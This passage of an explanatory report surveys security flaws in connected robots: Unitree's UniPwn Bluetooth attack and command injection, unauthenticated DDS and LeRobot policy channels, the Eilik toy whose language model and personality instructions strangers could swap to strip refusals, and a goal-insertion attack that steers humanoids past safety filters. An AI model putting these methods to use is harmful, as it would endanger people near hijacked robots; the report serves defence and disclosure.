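INCIBE scores the missing login and the lockout at 8.7 out of 10, and the hidden second session at 7.7 because it considers that attack more complex. The scores cover the robot's data and operation and record no effect on anything beyond the robot, so they leave out injury to a person nearby. NVD's *CVE-2026-12991 Detail* (2026) repeats INCIBE's 8.7 for the lockout. NVD, the US database, had not made its own assessment.

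The advisory listed no solution in July, and its wording was unchanged when Modern Robotics & A.I. checked on 4 December. As a supplier to armed forces, Ghost Robotics may have told its customers about a repair privately. INCIBE lists none of the three flaws as exploited. An earlier INCIBE advisory on the robot, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), lists one critical and two high-severity flaws in version 0.27.2.

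Until a fix arrives, operators' main defence is to limit who can join the robot's Wi-Fi, for example with a strong password that few people know. The technology for a proper fix already exists. Sabouri rates protections for communication links as proven in the field, unlike most defences for robots' sensors, and notes that Boston Dynamics gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic keys.

### The G1's radio remote control

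Owners can also steer the G1 with a handheld remote that has its own radio link. This link needs neither Wi-Fi nor the cloud, so it stays open even when the owner takes the robot off the internet.

Qu and colleagues examined the link for their 39C3 talk. Unitree had removed the markings from the radio chip, but the researchers worked out from the signals that it uses LoRa, a low-power radio technology. They found no encryption and only very weak authentication, according to heise. The robot distinguishes its own remote from others by a two-byte value, which the researchers found by trying the 65,536 possibilities. In a recorded demonstration, they steered a G1 without ever having physical access to it or knowing its pairing password.

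Without encryption, an attacker in radio range can do most of what an attacker on the network path can. They can listen to commands and send their own, and could presumably drown out the real remote with a stronger signal. The demonstration covered sending commands, but it is less clear from what distance this works, which matters a lot in a public place.

Unitree told the researchers that it can fix the radio flaw only in the next hardware generation. Presumably the radio parts in current robots and remotes can't run stronger protection, or Unitree has no way to update them. Unitree fixed the missing ownership check in its cloud with one change on a server, but the radio flaw will remain in every G1 already sold.

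### Mobile and private networks

A robot with a SIM card sends its traffic over a mobile network instead of the building's Wi-Fi, so other people on that Wi-Fi are no longer on the path. In 4G and 5G networks, the card and the operator authenticate each other and encrypt the radio link. But the encryption ends inside the operator's network, and from there the traffic normally crosses the internet to the maker's servers. The operator's staff, its equipment suppliers and every network further along are therefore still on the path. 4G also encrypts customers' data without checking whether it has been altered over the air, while 5G lets operators add that check.

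ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025), a record of the critical flaw described in the earlier Vision 60 advisory, notes that the robot accepts remote connections over Wi-Fi and 4G/LTE. INCIBE's advisory of July 2026 assumes an attacker on the local network. No published account reports that the same control interface is also reachable over the mobile connection, but if it is, the attacker might not have to be near the robot.

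A private network such as CloudMinds' further limits attackers' access to the link. This is worth doing, but it makes network membership the only barrier, so there is no further check on an employee with access or an infected computer inside the network. The Vision 60's own Wi-Fi is also a private network, and the robot's flaws are so serious because it accepts commands from anyone who has joined.

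With end-to-end protection, the operator's device and the robot encrypt and verify every message themselves, so the protection doesn't depend on who runs the networks in between. A TLS connection to a message broker doesn't achieve this, because the broker decrypts each message before passing it on. The drawback of end-to-end protection is that the cloud service can't read the commands, so it can't block dangerous ones. The robot then has to check whether the operator is allowed to order each movement.

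## Bluetooth setup and the robot's internal message bus

Encryption on the internet link protects a robot only once it is online. A new humanoid has no keyboard for entering a Wi-Fi password, so setup uses a phone and Bluetooth. Until setup is finished, the robot must accept or refuse the phone without a cloud connection of its own.

### What the setup channel can change

The Bluetooth channel is used to connect the robot to a Wi-Fi network. Unitree's setup software can also make the robot create its own Wi-Fi network. Neither setting turns on a camera or moves the robot.

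Choosing the robot's network still gives a stranger a lot of power. If the robot joins the stranger's Wi-Fi, its traffic goes through the stranger's router, which makes the stranger an on-path attacker. The robot also shares a local network with the stranger's computers, and some robots, such as the Vision 60, accept commands from any machine on their network.

Makers can't permanently close the Bluetooth setup channel after its first use, because owners replace routers, change passwords and move robots between buildings. A robot with outdated Wi-Fi settings stays offline until someone nearby sends it new ones. A maker could at least open the channel only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on the robot's body, which would keep out a stranger across the room.

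The cloud checks accounts, ownership bindings and topic permissions only when a request reaches its servers. An attacker who uses a serious Bluetooth flaw to gain root access can bypass these checks by opening the camera or starting the motors on the robot itself. The maker may not notice, since the attacker can use the robot's stored credentials to keep sending normal-looking status reports.

### UniPwn: the same key in every robot

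On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre, who had earlier found the Go1 tunnel, published a Bluetooth attack called UniPwn. It gives someone within radio range root access to Unitree's G1 and H1 humanoids and its Go2 and B2 robot dogs. IEEE Spectrum described it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that it was aware of.

Unitree encrypted its robots' Bluetooth setup messages but put the same key in every unit. Anyone who extracted it from one robot could write valid messages for all of them. Makris posted the keys on X in July 2025.

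The robot checked whether a sender was allowed to change its settings by looking for one fixed word in the decrypted message, and that word was also the same on every robot. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) calls this "trivial handshake security".

A secret unique to each robot would have made the attack much harder. If Unitree had printed a different random code on a card in each box, someone who took apart their own G1 would still not have had the code for another G1.

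After accepting a message, the robot inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a text command and ran it with root access. Some punctuation marks have a special meaning in such commands, for example to separate one command from the next. Unitree's software did not neutralise these marks, so a "password" could contain a command, which the robot would also run as root. Programmers call this command injection. Shark's vacuums had a similar fault, but the text came from a cloud document.

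The usual fix is to pass the Wi-Fi password to the network software as plain data, so that it can't run as a command, and to run the setup program under an account that can change only Wi-Fi settings. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the advisory on this part of UniPwn, points out that a better login would keep strangers out but would still let any authenticated user gain root access. For example, a hotel employee with permission to change the robot's Wi-Fi could still take over the whole machine.

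The severity score understates the flaw. AHA! estimated it at 7.3 out of 10 by assuming that the attacker has already logged in, an assumption it calls "somewhat misleading" because the login is so easy to bypass. The score also assumes that the attack doesn't interrupt the robot's operation, but the researchers' published demonstration reboots the robot. Changing both assumptions in the standard formula raises the score to 8.8.

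An attacker could do worse than reboot the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could plant a program in the robot's start-up routine that sends out data and blocks new firmware. The robot would still appear to walk normally, but Unitree's fix could not be installed. Makris was also worried about the Nottinghamshire police in the United Kingdom, who had begun testing a Go2. He said the force had ignored the researchers' attempts to warn it before they published.

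### Unitree's response to UniPwn

The researchers first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated on 20 July that a fix might take years. Unitree said in late September that most of its fixes were complete, but AHA! noted on 7 October that recent updates did not address the flaw.

Unitree has not publicly explained why a fix might take so long. One difficulty is that the phone app and the robot have to change together, and robots in warehouses still have the old firmware. Each of those robots has to go through the vulnerable Bluetooth setup before it can download the fix.

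It is unclear from the public records which models and firmware versions have the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists the G1 and H1 up to firmware 1.4.4, and the Go2 and B2 up to 1.1.8. AHA! says these were the last versions it tested on the G1 and Go2, so the limits may only reflect where testing stopped. INCIBE adds that all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code, which is probably why the H1 has the same limit as the G1. Recorded Future also names the R1, a cheaper Unitree humanoid.

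Later G1 firmware seems to have dropped the shared key. Хакер lists 1.4.5 as the earliest version vulnerable to Laflamme's 2026 Bluetooth attack (CVE-2026-76640), which required the key of one particular robot. If the change came with 1.4.5, as the version numbers suggest, Unitree made in less than a year a change it had said might take years, but lost much of the benefit because its server did not check ownership. According to Paganini, the newer software also still copied text from an overlong Wi-Fi password into a configuration file without filtering it.

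In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and to disable Bluetooth. An isolated network limits what an intruder can reach from the robot after a Bluetooth attack, but it does not prevent the attack. Disabling Bluetooth would, but he told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real," so apparently an owner has to break into the robot to do it.

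### How programs find each other over DDS

A stranger on the same network as a robot may also be able to reach DDS, the robot's internal message system. DDS lets programs find each other without a central server. Each program joins a numbered group called a domain and tells the other members which topics it publishes and subscribes to. DDS then connects the publishers and subscribers of each topic directly.

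DDS is convenient for engineers, who can add a new sensor or test program without changing the rest of the robot. However, it has no central broker that all messages pass through and that could refuse a request. DDS offers encryption and access rules, but they are optional. Without them, any computer that reaches the network can join the domain, and programs that receive its messages can't tell them from those of the robot's own software.

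A stranger who joins the message bus can read whatever the robot's programs share, which on the G1 includes the laser-scanner map, and can send requests to move the robot or change how it works.

### CVE-2026-27509: a program behind a button

The Go2 robot dog had this weakness in its custom routine feature. The owner can build a routine from ready-made blocks in the phone app and assign it to a button on the handheld controller. The robot stores the routine as a program and runs it with root access when someone presses the button.

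NVD records that the Go2 did not check who sent such a program over DDS. Someone on the robot's network could store their own program on it and attach the program to a button. The owner would start it by pressing that button, perhaps days after the attacker had left, and it would remain on the robot after a restart. The flaw affects firmware 1.1.7 to 1.1.9, and 1.1.11 on the EDU version for developers.

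Laflamme (2026) says in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* that he and Ruikai Peng found the flaw two days after receiving their Go2 on 24 October 2025. When Unitree asked them to try firmware 1.1.11, the attack no longer worked, because that version hid the DDS topics the attack relied on. But the robot still ran whatever program it received, and the same day they reached the same code by altering the routines stored in the phone app (CVE-2026-27510).

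Unitree handled this report much better than UniPwn. It replied within a day, had reproduced the DDS attack by 10 November and launched an official reporting programme on 19 November. Firmware 1.1.13, released on 24 February 2026, contains the patches, according to Laflamme, who cites the company's security team. He expects the DDS flaw to remain in the EDU version because of that version's purpose.

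Developers buy the EDU robots to send them commands from their own programs, and a strict lock would take away much of what they paid for. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), robotics engineer Lin Yipei said that about 80 percent of Unitree's four-legged robots went into research, education and consumer use the previous year, often with remote login and low-level control switched on for easier debugging. Makers of mature products such as cars usually turn these functions off. An EDU robot could give the owner's programs access without opening itself to every computer on the network if it accepted commands only from machines its owner had approved. This would take a laboratory a few minutes to set up.

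### CVE-2026-76639: from the chat program to root access

The G1 EDU's unauthenticated WebRTC bridge passed messages from the local network to DDS, so an attacker did not need to join DDS directly. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* classifies this flaw as missing authentication for a critical function.

The bridge led to the robot's chat program, which accepts uploaded files as background knowledge for its conversations. The program did not properly check the names of these files. This fault, known as path traversal, meant an attacker could place a file outside the upload folder by including a path to another folder in its name.

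One of the folders within reach belonged to a service that runs script files. The service trusted any file in that folder, so it ran an uploaded "document" as a program with root access to the robot's motion computer. Paganini writes that the attack took five DDS messages and required no authentication.

Unitree could have stopped the attack by requiring a login on the bridge, by rejecting file names that lead out of the upload folder, or by making the script service run only files the company had signed. The last fix would help most against undiscovered flaws, because an intruder who found another way to write files still could not run them as root.

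INCIBE scores this flaw at 8.7 out of 10, and VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* scores the Go2 flaw at 8.5. The assessments differ only in that the Go2 flaw requires someone to press the button.

Both scores are based on an attacker who is already on the robot's network. A strong Wi-Fi password normally keeps strangers off it, but a flaw in Bluetooth setup removes that protection. Isolating a G1 EDU on a separate network would not have protected it from Laflamme, because his Bluetooth attack moved the robot to his own network.

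### The argument that UniPwn could spread

Makris and Finisterre called the UniPwn flaw "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could look for others in Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. This is possible in theory because a compromised Unitree robot can do everything the original attacker did. It has its own Bluetooth radio, it already holds the key for the next robot, and the attack requires no user action.

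AHA! describes how this might happen. In its scenario, police send a robot into a hostage situation, or to defuse a bomb, and it comes within Bluetooth range of the attacker. The attacker takes control and walks it back towards the other robots, which it compromises as it gets close. Unlike a typical computer worm, the robot doesn't have to wait for machines to connect, because it can walk to its next target.

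The claim that UniPwn can spread between robots was inferred from the design of the flaw. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* refers to wormable behaviour "observed in tests", but neither AHA! nor IEEE RAS describes a test in which UniPwn passed from one robot to another.

### The GEEKCon demonstration

Researchers from the security firm Darknavy reportedly showed an attack spreading between robots in late 2025 at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai used a spoken command to exploit the AI agent in a Unitree humanoid, then used that robot to take over others. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the hijacked robot infected an offline robot over a short-range radio link. Activant Capital's *Two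 Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) identifies the first robot as a G1 and reports that it struck a nearby mannequin on the head.

All three accounts are second-hand, and they differ on whether the attack reached one other robot or several. The takeover itself is better supported, because Qu repeated one in front of a reporter from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Qiao writes that after about a minute, the light on the humanoid's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. Darknavy's Xiao Xuangan explained that the attacker first gains remote control, then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly.

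Qiao's article does not mention GEEKCon, a mannequin or a second robot. The 39C3 abstract by Qu and colleagues, from the same firm, does not mention an attack spreading between robots, although their talk covered Bluetooth attacks. An attack may well have spread to an offline robot, but so far the evidence is reports by people who do not say they were there.

The reports also do not identify the flaw that let the attack spread between robots. It could have been UniPwn, because a shared key lets a hijacked robot attack another without the cloud, and AHA! had found the flaw still open on 7 October. Whichever flaw was used, keeping a robot off the internet does not block access through its radios.

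Unitree may not have the weakest security. Xiao told Yicai that his team had taken control of a robot dog from another Chinese maker, Deep Robotics, in an hour. Yicai found that Unitree had set up a security department in the second half of 2025, while Deep Robotics and the humanoid maker EngineAI had not.

### From two robots to a warehouse

Laflamme's spread from one G1 to a second in the same room is still the largest for which the number of machines has been published. Recorded Future's report, by contrast, treats simultaneous control of many robots as a consequence of UniPwn. In its hypothetical munitions factory, a command sent to one of 100 humanoids passes to every robot within ten metres.

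A rough calculation shows how much depends on the building. If *N* robots stand at random on a floor of area *A*, the Bluetooth range is *r* and a share *v* of the robots is vulnerable, the average number of targets in range of one robot is:

targets = (*N* − 1) × *v* × π*r*² ÷ *A*

Take the 100 robots and the ten-metre range from Recorded Future's scenario, and suppose that the factory floor measures 100 by 50 metres. If every robot is vulnerable, each has about six targets in range:

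99 × 1 × 314 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 6.2

If the owner has repaired half of the robots, the average number of targets falls to about three. With only five robots on the same floor, all vulnerable, the average is 0.25, so an infected robot would usually have no other robot to infect. If the average is below one, the attack will probably die out quickly. Even if it is above one, the attack can stall where a group of robots is out of range of the rest.

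The formula leaves out walls and the edges of the floor, which reduce the number of targets, and it assumes that the robots stand still. Humanoids that carry boxes all day will pass many more of their neighbours, and an attacker can steer one towards the others. Real Bluetooth range also varies a lot, and because *r* is squared, doubling the range quadruples the number of targets.

TechRadar considered a real robot-to-robot infection unlikely in 2025. It said success in a test doesn't guarantee rapid spread, which also depends on the distance between robots, differences in firmware, the speed of patching and how operators run their networks. That judgement was reasonable when few places had more than a handful of humanoids, but it becomes weaker as companies buy them by the hundred, because those robots will tend to be the same model, run the same firmware and work close together.

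How the maker handles keys may matter more than distance. Under UniPwn, a hijacked robot already had the key to all its neighbours. The ownership check that Unitree added to its cloud in July 2026 should stop most automatic spread between G1 EDUs with different owners. It would help much less in a company that registers its whole fleet to one account, because that account's password would give an attacker the key to every robot in the building.

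## Remote control policies and commands that arrive wrong, late or not at all

An intruder with root access to a robot's motion computer can make it move as they like. If the robot gets its movements from a policy server, an intruder who takes over the server can do much the same without breaking into the robot. Even a server that hasn't been compromised can endanger people when its commands arrive too late.

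### How a policy server moves a robot

A policy is a program, usually a large neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it should do next. Developers train it on recordings of people or robots doing the task. When the policy runs on a remote computer, the robot and the server keep repeating the same exchange:

1. The robot takes a picture with each camera, reads the angle of each joint and sends all of this to the server, often with an instruction such as "put the cup on the tray".

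2. The policy computes an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. One action might contain a target angle for each arm joint and a walking speed.

3. The server sends the chunk back, and the robot carries out the actions one after another at a fixed rate. Its own balance software turns them into motor commands that keep it upright.

4. Before the actions run out, the robot sends new pictures and asks for the next chunk.

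A chunk of 50 actions lasts one second if the robot carries out 50 actions per second. If the server sent actions one at a time, the robot would need a reply every 20 milliseconds, which an ordinary internet connection can't guarantee. With chunks, the robot only has to request the next chunk early enough for it to arrive before the current one runs out. If sending the pictures, computing the actions and returning the reply take 200 milliseconds altogether, the robot must send its request while it still has at least ten actions left.

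Most of the traffic goes from the robot to the server. A chunk of 50 actions for 30 joints, at four bytes per number, is 6,000 bytes. Three compressed pictures of 50 kilobytes each are together 25 times as large and take 60 milliseconds to send at 20 megabits per second.

Developers accept this dependence on the network because large policies need a lot of memory and electricity. A policy with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills six gigabytes. A graphics processor that runs it quickly may draw 300 watts, which would empty a 500-watt-hour battery in under two hours, even if the motors used nothing. Robots can also share a server. If it computes a chunk in 100 milliseconds and each robot needs one per second, it can serve up to ten robots. Researchers can try a new policy on the server without changing anything on the robot. Smaller learned policies can run on the robot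 without a server.

### LeRobot's unprotected channel

LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for training and running robot policies, supports the Unitree G1 among other robots. It lets a robot request action chunks from a policy server. This exchange had a flaw, CVE-2026-25874, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The channel had no authentication or encryption, and the software read incoming data unsafely.

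To send a picture or a list of joint angles, a program converts it into bytes, and the receiving program rebuilds it. Some data formats can rebuild almost any kind of object because the bytes can specify code for the receiver to run. This is convenient between programs that trust each other, but on an open channel it lets an attacker run their own code on the receiving computer.

Authentication would have stopped strangers from sending the server data in the unsafe format. A safer format that carries only numbers and text would have prevented this kind of takeover, but without authentication, strangers could still have sent the server requests and slowed it down for the real robots. Encryption would have stopped someone on the network path from reading the camera pictures.

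An intruder who controls the server receives every picture the connected robots send and can reply to each of them with any action chunk. A malicious chunk is a list of joint angles like any other, so the robot is unlikely to recognise it. A watchdog, the timer that triggers a safe behaviour when commands stop, does not help because commands keep arriving.

If the software on the robot rebuilds replies in the same unsafe way, an attacker who controls the server could also run programs on the robot. On a G1 EDU, these would probably run on the developer computer. An owner was able to make the robot walk from a tablet connected to that computer's network.

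Who can reach a policy server depends on where its operator puts it. An attacker has to get into a laboratory's network before reaching a server inside it, but anyone on the internet can reach a server on a rented cloud machine that accepts connections from anywhere. A score of 9.8 is based on the second situation.

This fix is harder to deploy than Unitree's change to its ownership check, because each laboratory installs LeRobot on its own machines and there is no central server to correct. A corrected release protects a laboratory only after someone installs it on the policy server, and probably on the robot as well, since both must use the same login and data format. Operators should look for the CVE number in the release notes for their version, because a recently installed version may still lack the fix. Until they confirm that the fix is included, they can set the server to accept connections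 only from their own robots, for example through an encrypted tunnel.

### Eilik: a robot whose model strangers could replace

The clearest public case of a stranger replacing a robot's remote model involves a toy. Eilik and Eiliko are small desktop robots from the Chinese company Energize Lab. They can't walk, and the Eiliko weighs about 230 grams, but they hold conversations much as a G1 does. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, the robot sends speech to servers in Beijing, where Alibaba's language model Qwen composes an answer, which the robot plays in a synthetic voice.

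Sammy Azdoufal, who had earlier gained access to thousands of DJI vacuums, bought one of the robots in 2026 and studied its app. Every server address in the app used unencrypted HTTP, and some of the servers did not require a login. The open settings let him switch the robot to a model of his choice, change its voice and rewrite the instructions that set its personality. He tried this in English and French with natural-sounding voices. The server had left out the authenticated(*u*) condition from the cloud's permission check, so it did not require even the free account that Laflamme needed for the G1.

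Azdoufal says that owners would see no sign of the change. That is plausible for a small robot that normally gets its voice from a server, though he did not test it on owners unaware of the experiment. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes a test with a reporter from The Verge who bought an Eiliko in August. After Azdoufal altered the robot's memory and its model's responses, it called the reporter by the wrong name, made up a fatal car crash involving both parents and claimed that the Earth is flat.

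Some safeguards still worked after these changes, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car. In a later test, after the reporter had reconnected it to the internet, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. A language model's refusals come partly from its training and partly from its instructions, so someone who can replace both can presumably remove the refusals.

Azdoufal told The Verge that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once. Nobody has tested this, but it is consistent with one set of servers controlling every robot's replies.

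Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* reports that nine CVEs for these products were published on 15 October 2026, four of them critical, with a highest score of 9.9. CVE-2026-105038, for the open model setting, scored 9.8. Others concern a default administrator password and updates that the robot downloads without checking them. Intruders had already broken into one of the company's servers. According to Cybernews, they came in through the website of a Pakistani college on the same server and installed malicious software in March 2026. Azdoufal judged that they were "one permission check away from replacing the firmware", but there is no evidence that they did so.

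When the findings came out, 42 of the 44 problems that Azdoufal could check remotely were still open, according to Clubic. The Verge had written to ten company addresses over more than a month without a useful answer. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta* reports that Energize Lab has since apologised, closed outside access, disabled the interface for changing the robots' replies and suspended their long-term memory. The newspaper cites no independent test of these repairs.

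A hijacked toy can frighten or mislead a child. The same flaw in a humanoid whose chat program can also request movements would let a stranger make the robot wave or walk. The harm depends on which movements the maker lets the chat program request. An attacker can do much less damage through a model that can only choose among ten gestures than through one that can set a walking speed.

### Why the Eilik figures differ

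News reports give several sizes for the Eilik case, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 171,000 | Robots made, most of them Eiliko |
| About 74,500 | Robots registered to a user account |
| 61,500 to 68,000 | Robots that connected to the cloud within the past year |
| 103,956 | Distinct household internet addresses, Eiliko only |
| 8.3 million or 13 million | Stored conversations |

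The "entire fleet of 68,000" in headlines is the upper estimate of active robots. It excludes roughly 100,000 robots that the company made but that did not connect in the past year. Active robots are the right group to count for remote takeover, since a robot that never connects can't receive a changed reply.

There are more household internet addresses than registered robots. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time, and owners also take the toys to other places, so one robot can appear under several addresses. The address count is therefore a poor estimate of the number of homes.

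The two conversation totals are harder to reconcile. Cybernews reports 8.3 million conversations in an Alibaba database in Beijing, while TechSpot and Clubic repeat The Verge's figure of 13 million. The smaller number may cover only one of several databases, or the two counts may define a conversation differently. Across 68,000 robots, the totals average about 122 and 191 conversations per robot, both plausible for a talking toy.

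The accounts differ less on the number of children's profiles, which is "almost 32,000" in one and more than 31,000 in the others. Clubic and Türkiye Gazetesi give this figure for the United States alone, whereas Cybernews appears to give a total for all countries.

### How far a robot walks without new commands

An action chunk lets the robot keep moving through a short network failure, but it also keeps the robot moving when it should stop. A humanoid walking briskly at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres during a one-second chunk. The policy plans every step from pictures taken before the chunk begins, so if a child runs into the corridor just after the robot takes them, the remaining actions do not account for the child.

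A watchdog limits this. Each valid command resets the timer, and if the timer runs out, the robot begins to stop. With a half-second watchdog, the robot covers

1.5 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.75 m

before it starts to stop. It then needs more distance to slow down, namely the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If it slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, that is another 0.75 metres:

1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m

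| Watchdog | Distance before stopping begins, at 0.5 m/s | The same at 1.5 m/s | Total distance at 1.5 m/s, with braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.05 m | 0.15 m | 0.90 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.13 m | 0.38 m | 1.13 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.25 m | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
| 1 s | 0.50 m | 1.50 m | 2.25 m |

Walking speed affects stopping distance more than the timer does. Reducing a shop robot's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts the distance it travels before braking to a third and its braking distance to a ninth.

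The table assumes that the timer starts when the last chunk arrives. A designer might instead start it when the robot has used up its last action. If the robot keeps walking at its last commanded speed until the timer runs out, it covers 1.5 metres while finishing the chunk, 0.75 metres while the timer runs and 0.75 metres while braking, three metres in total. Robots from two makers that both advertise a half-second watchdog could therefore stop in very different distances.

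A short watchdog also needs more server capacity. If a half-second timer starts when a chunk arrives, the next chunk must arrive well before the timer runs out, perhaps every 250 milliseconds, and replace what remains of the old one. The server that could handle ten robots at one chunk per second could then handle only two. A very short timer would also stop the robot whenever the Wi-Fi briefly drops. If the connection drops for 300 milliseconds a few times an hour, a quarter-second watchdog will halt the robot each time, while a half-second one will not. Staff who find the robot frozen in a doorway several times a day may well ask for the watchdog to be switched off.

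### Old commands that arrive on schedule

A watchdog that only checks whether commands arrive will miss old ones. If an overloaded server or an on-path attacker delays every chunk by two seconds, new chunks still come in at the usual intervals, so the timer never runs out. But the robot is acting on pictures that are two seconds old, and it has walked three metres since they were taken.

The robot can detect a late chunk of actions by numbering each set of pictures it sends. The server returns the number with the chunk, and the robot looks up when it took those pictures and discards the chunk if they are more than, say, 300 milliseconds old. The robot uses only its own clock, so the two computers' clocks don't have to agree. This catches delay but not a malicious server, which can attach a recent number to any chunk.

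If a chunk of actions arrives 200 milliseconds after the pictures were taken, its first ten actions are already out of date, and the robot should skip them. If it starts from the first action instead, it will try to return its arm to where it was a fifth of a second ago. For a hand moving at half a metre per second, this means a backward jerk of about ten centimetres.

### Why cutting the power is not a safe stop

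When the watchdog timer expires, the robot needs a safe response. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can simply cut its power, which closes the brakes on its joints and holds it in place. This is a category 0 stop under IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

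A standing humanoid needs its motors to stay up. If it loses power and its joints go limp, it collapses. An object in free fall drops half a metre in about a third of a second, and a collapsing robot takes only somewhat longer, so a person next to it hardly has time to step away. A G1 releases about 200 joules in the fall, and anything it was carrying falls too.

The gentlest alternative is to take a step or two, stop and keep balancing. The robot can also sit or kneel before it switches off. If kneeling leaves the centre of mass only 20 centimetres to fall, cutting the power releases about 80 joules instead of 200. But the robot needs a level floor and some free space, which it won't have on a staircase or beside a hospital bed, and it should put down a heavy box first. None of these choices suits every situation. In *Not an Accident*, a study of collision protection in humanoids, Bao, Li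 and colleagues (2026) warn that existing emergency stops, and moves to a fixed recovery pose, can make a humanoid fall or hit something, and they call for a stop that adapts to the robot's situation.

Every alternative to cutting the power relies on working motion software. That is a reasonable assumption when the network has failed, but not when an intruder has root access to the motion computer, since the intruder's program can ignore a request to kneel. A switch that physically cuts the power will still work, but the robot will fall. A designer could combine the two by giving the software two seconds to bring the robot down safely before a separate circuit cuts the power regardless. Hostile software could still use those two seconds to walk the robot three metres at 1.5 metres per second.

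Standards bodies have only recently begun to address safe stops for robots that need power to stay upright. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was developed around machines that stay in place without power. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively control their stability, on legs or on wheels. Such projects commonly take around three years, and meanwhile makers decide for themselves what counts as a safe stop. Because the new standard is for industrial robots, it may not define a safe stop for humanoids in shops or homes.

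### What a safety filter checks

A safety filter is meant to catch wrong commands that arrive on time, which neither a watchdog nor an emergency stop deals with. It is a program on the robot that checks each proposed command before it reaches the motors. If the command appears safe, the filter passes it on. If not, it searches for the closest safe command. Because the check doesn't depend on where a command came from, the filter is an attractive last defence against a hijacked policy server.

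The filters that Bao and colleagues study measure danger with a number called the safety index. In its simplest form, for a robot that has to keep its hand at least 10 centimetres from a shelf, it is:

safety index = 10 cm − actual distance

The index is −10 when the hand is 20 centimetres away and +2 when it is 8 centimetres away, and anything at or below zero counts as safe. Writing *u* for the command that the motors receive, *u*₀ for the proposed one and *φ* for the index, the filter solves a small problem in every control cycle:

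choose the *u* closest to *u*₀ such that *φ* falls by at least *D* per second

The escape rate *D* determines how quickly the robot must get out of danger. The main types of filter differ in how they set *D*.

- **Safe Set Algorithm (SSA):** once the index is above zero, it must fall at a fixed rate. With 5 centimetres per second, the hand in the example is back at the right distance after 0.4 seconds.

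- **Sublevel Safe Set (SSS):** the required rate is proportional to the violation. With a factor of 2 per second, the index must fall by 4 centimetres per second at first and more slowly as the hand recovers.

- **Control barrier function (CBF):** the proportional rule applies even before any violation. With the same factor, a hand 20 centimetres from the shelf may approach at no more than 20 centimetres per second, and at 15 centimetres it may approach at only 10.

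A humanoid has many body parts and may have obstacles on several sides, so the requirements can contradict each other. Relaxed versions of all three filters are allowed to break a requirement, but with a penalty. Another variant, the projected SSA, first finds the smallest violation that makes a movement possible, then follows the original command as closely as it can within that limit.

All of these filters check positions and speeds, and can act only on obstacles whose position the robot knows. A collision filter would not block a command to spill hot coffee or film a bedroom.

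### How a filter can obey its rule and still hit something

For a robot that controls acceleration, the index usually includes speed, so that a fast approach counts as more dangerous. Bao and colleagues show mathematically that slowing the hand can therefore lower the index as required while the hand is still getting closer to the shelf.

Suppose the index is the simple one plus 0.2 seconds times the speed of approach. The filter engages late, with the hand 8 centimetres from the shelf and approaching at 60 centimetres per second. The index is then 10 − 8 + 0.2 × 60 = 14. If the arm achieves exactly the escape rate that the filter demands, the equation gives these results:

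| Escape rate | Closest distance to the shelf | Deceleration needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm/s | Contact after about 0.25 s | 3.25 m/s² |
| 15 cm/s | 0.8 cm | 3.75 m/s² |
| 50 cm/s | 3.9 cm | 5.5 m/s² |

At 5 centimetres per second, the filter satisfies its rule but the hand still hits the shelf. Raising the rate helps only up to a point because the motors have limits. If this arm can slow by at most 4 metres per second every second, no command meets the requirement of 50 centimetres per second, so the filter's problem has no solution. Only rates between about 11 and 20 would work here, and that range would change with the speed, arm position or obstacle.

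### Steering a humanoid past its filter

Bao and colleagues, from Arizona State University and Carnegie Mellon University, used this gap in an attack they call goal insertion. The attacker is an ordinary user who has no access to the robot's software and cannot alter its sensors or network traffic, but can ask it to do something on the way to its current task. For example, a hospital visitor might ask a robot delivering medicine to fetch a glass of water first. The robot can complete each task separately, but the visitor's request leaves its body in a position or at a speed from which its filter cannot protect it when it resumes the original task.

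The attacker must know a lot in advance, including which filter the robot uses and its settings, where the obstacles are, and which task comes next. The researchers argue that a determined person can buy the same model and study it, as Laflamme did with the G1 and tokay0 with Shark's vacuums. They also assume that the robot accepts new tasks before finishing the current one.

They first searched for working attacks in simulation, using SPARK, a test system for humanoid safety filters, with a single obstacle. For each sampled task, they tried intermediate goals spaced five centimetres apart within a 30-centimetre cube and looked for an obstacle position that would make the second half of the movement fail. They found at least one attack on each of seven filters: the three above, their relaxed versions and the projected SSA.

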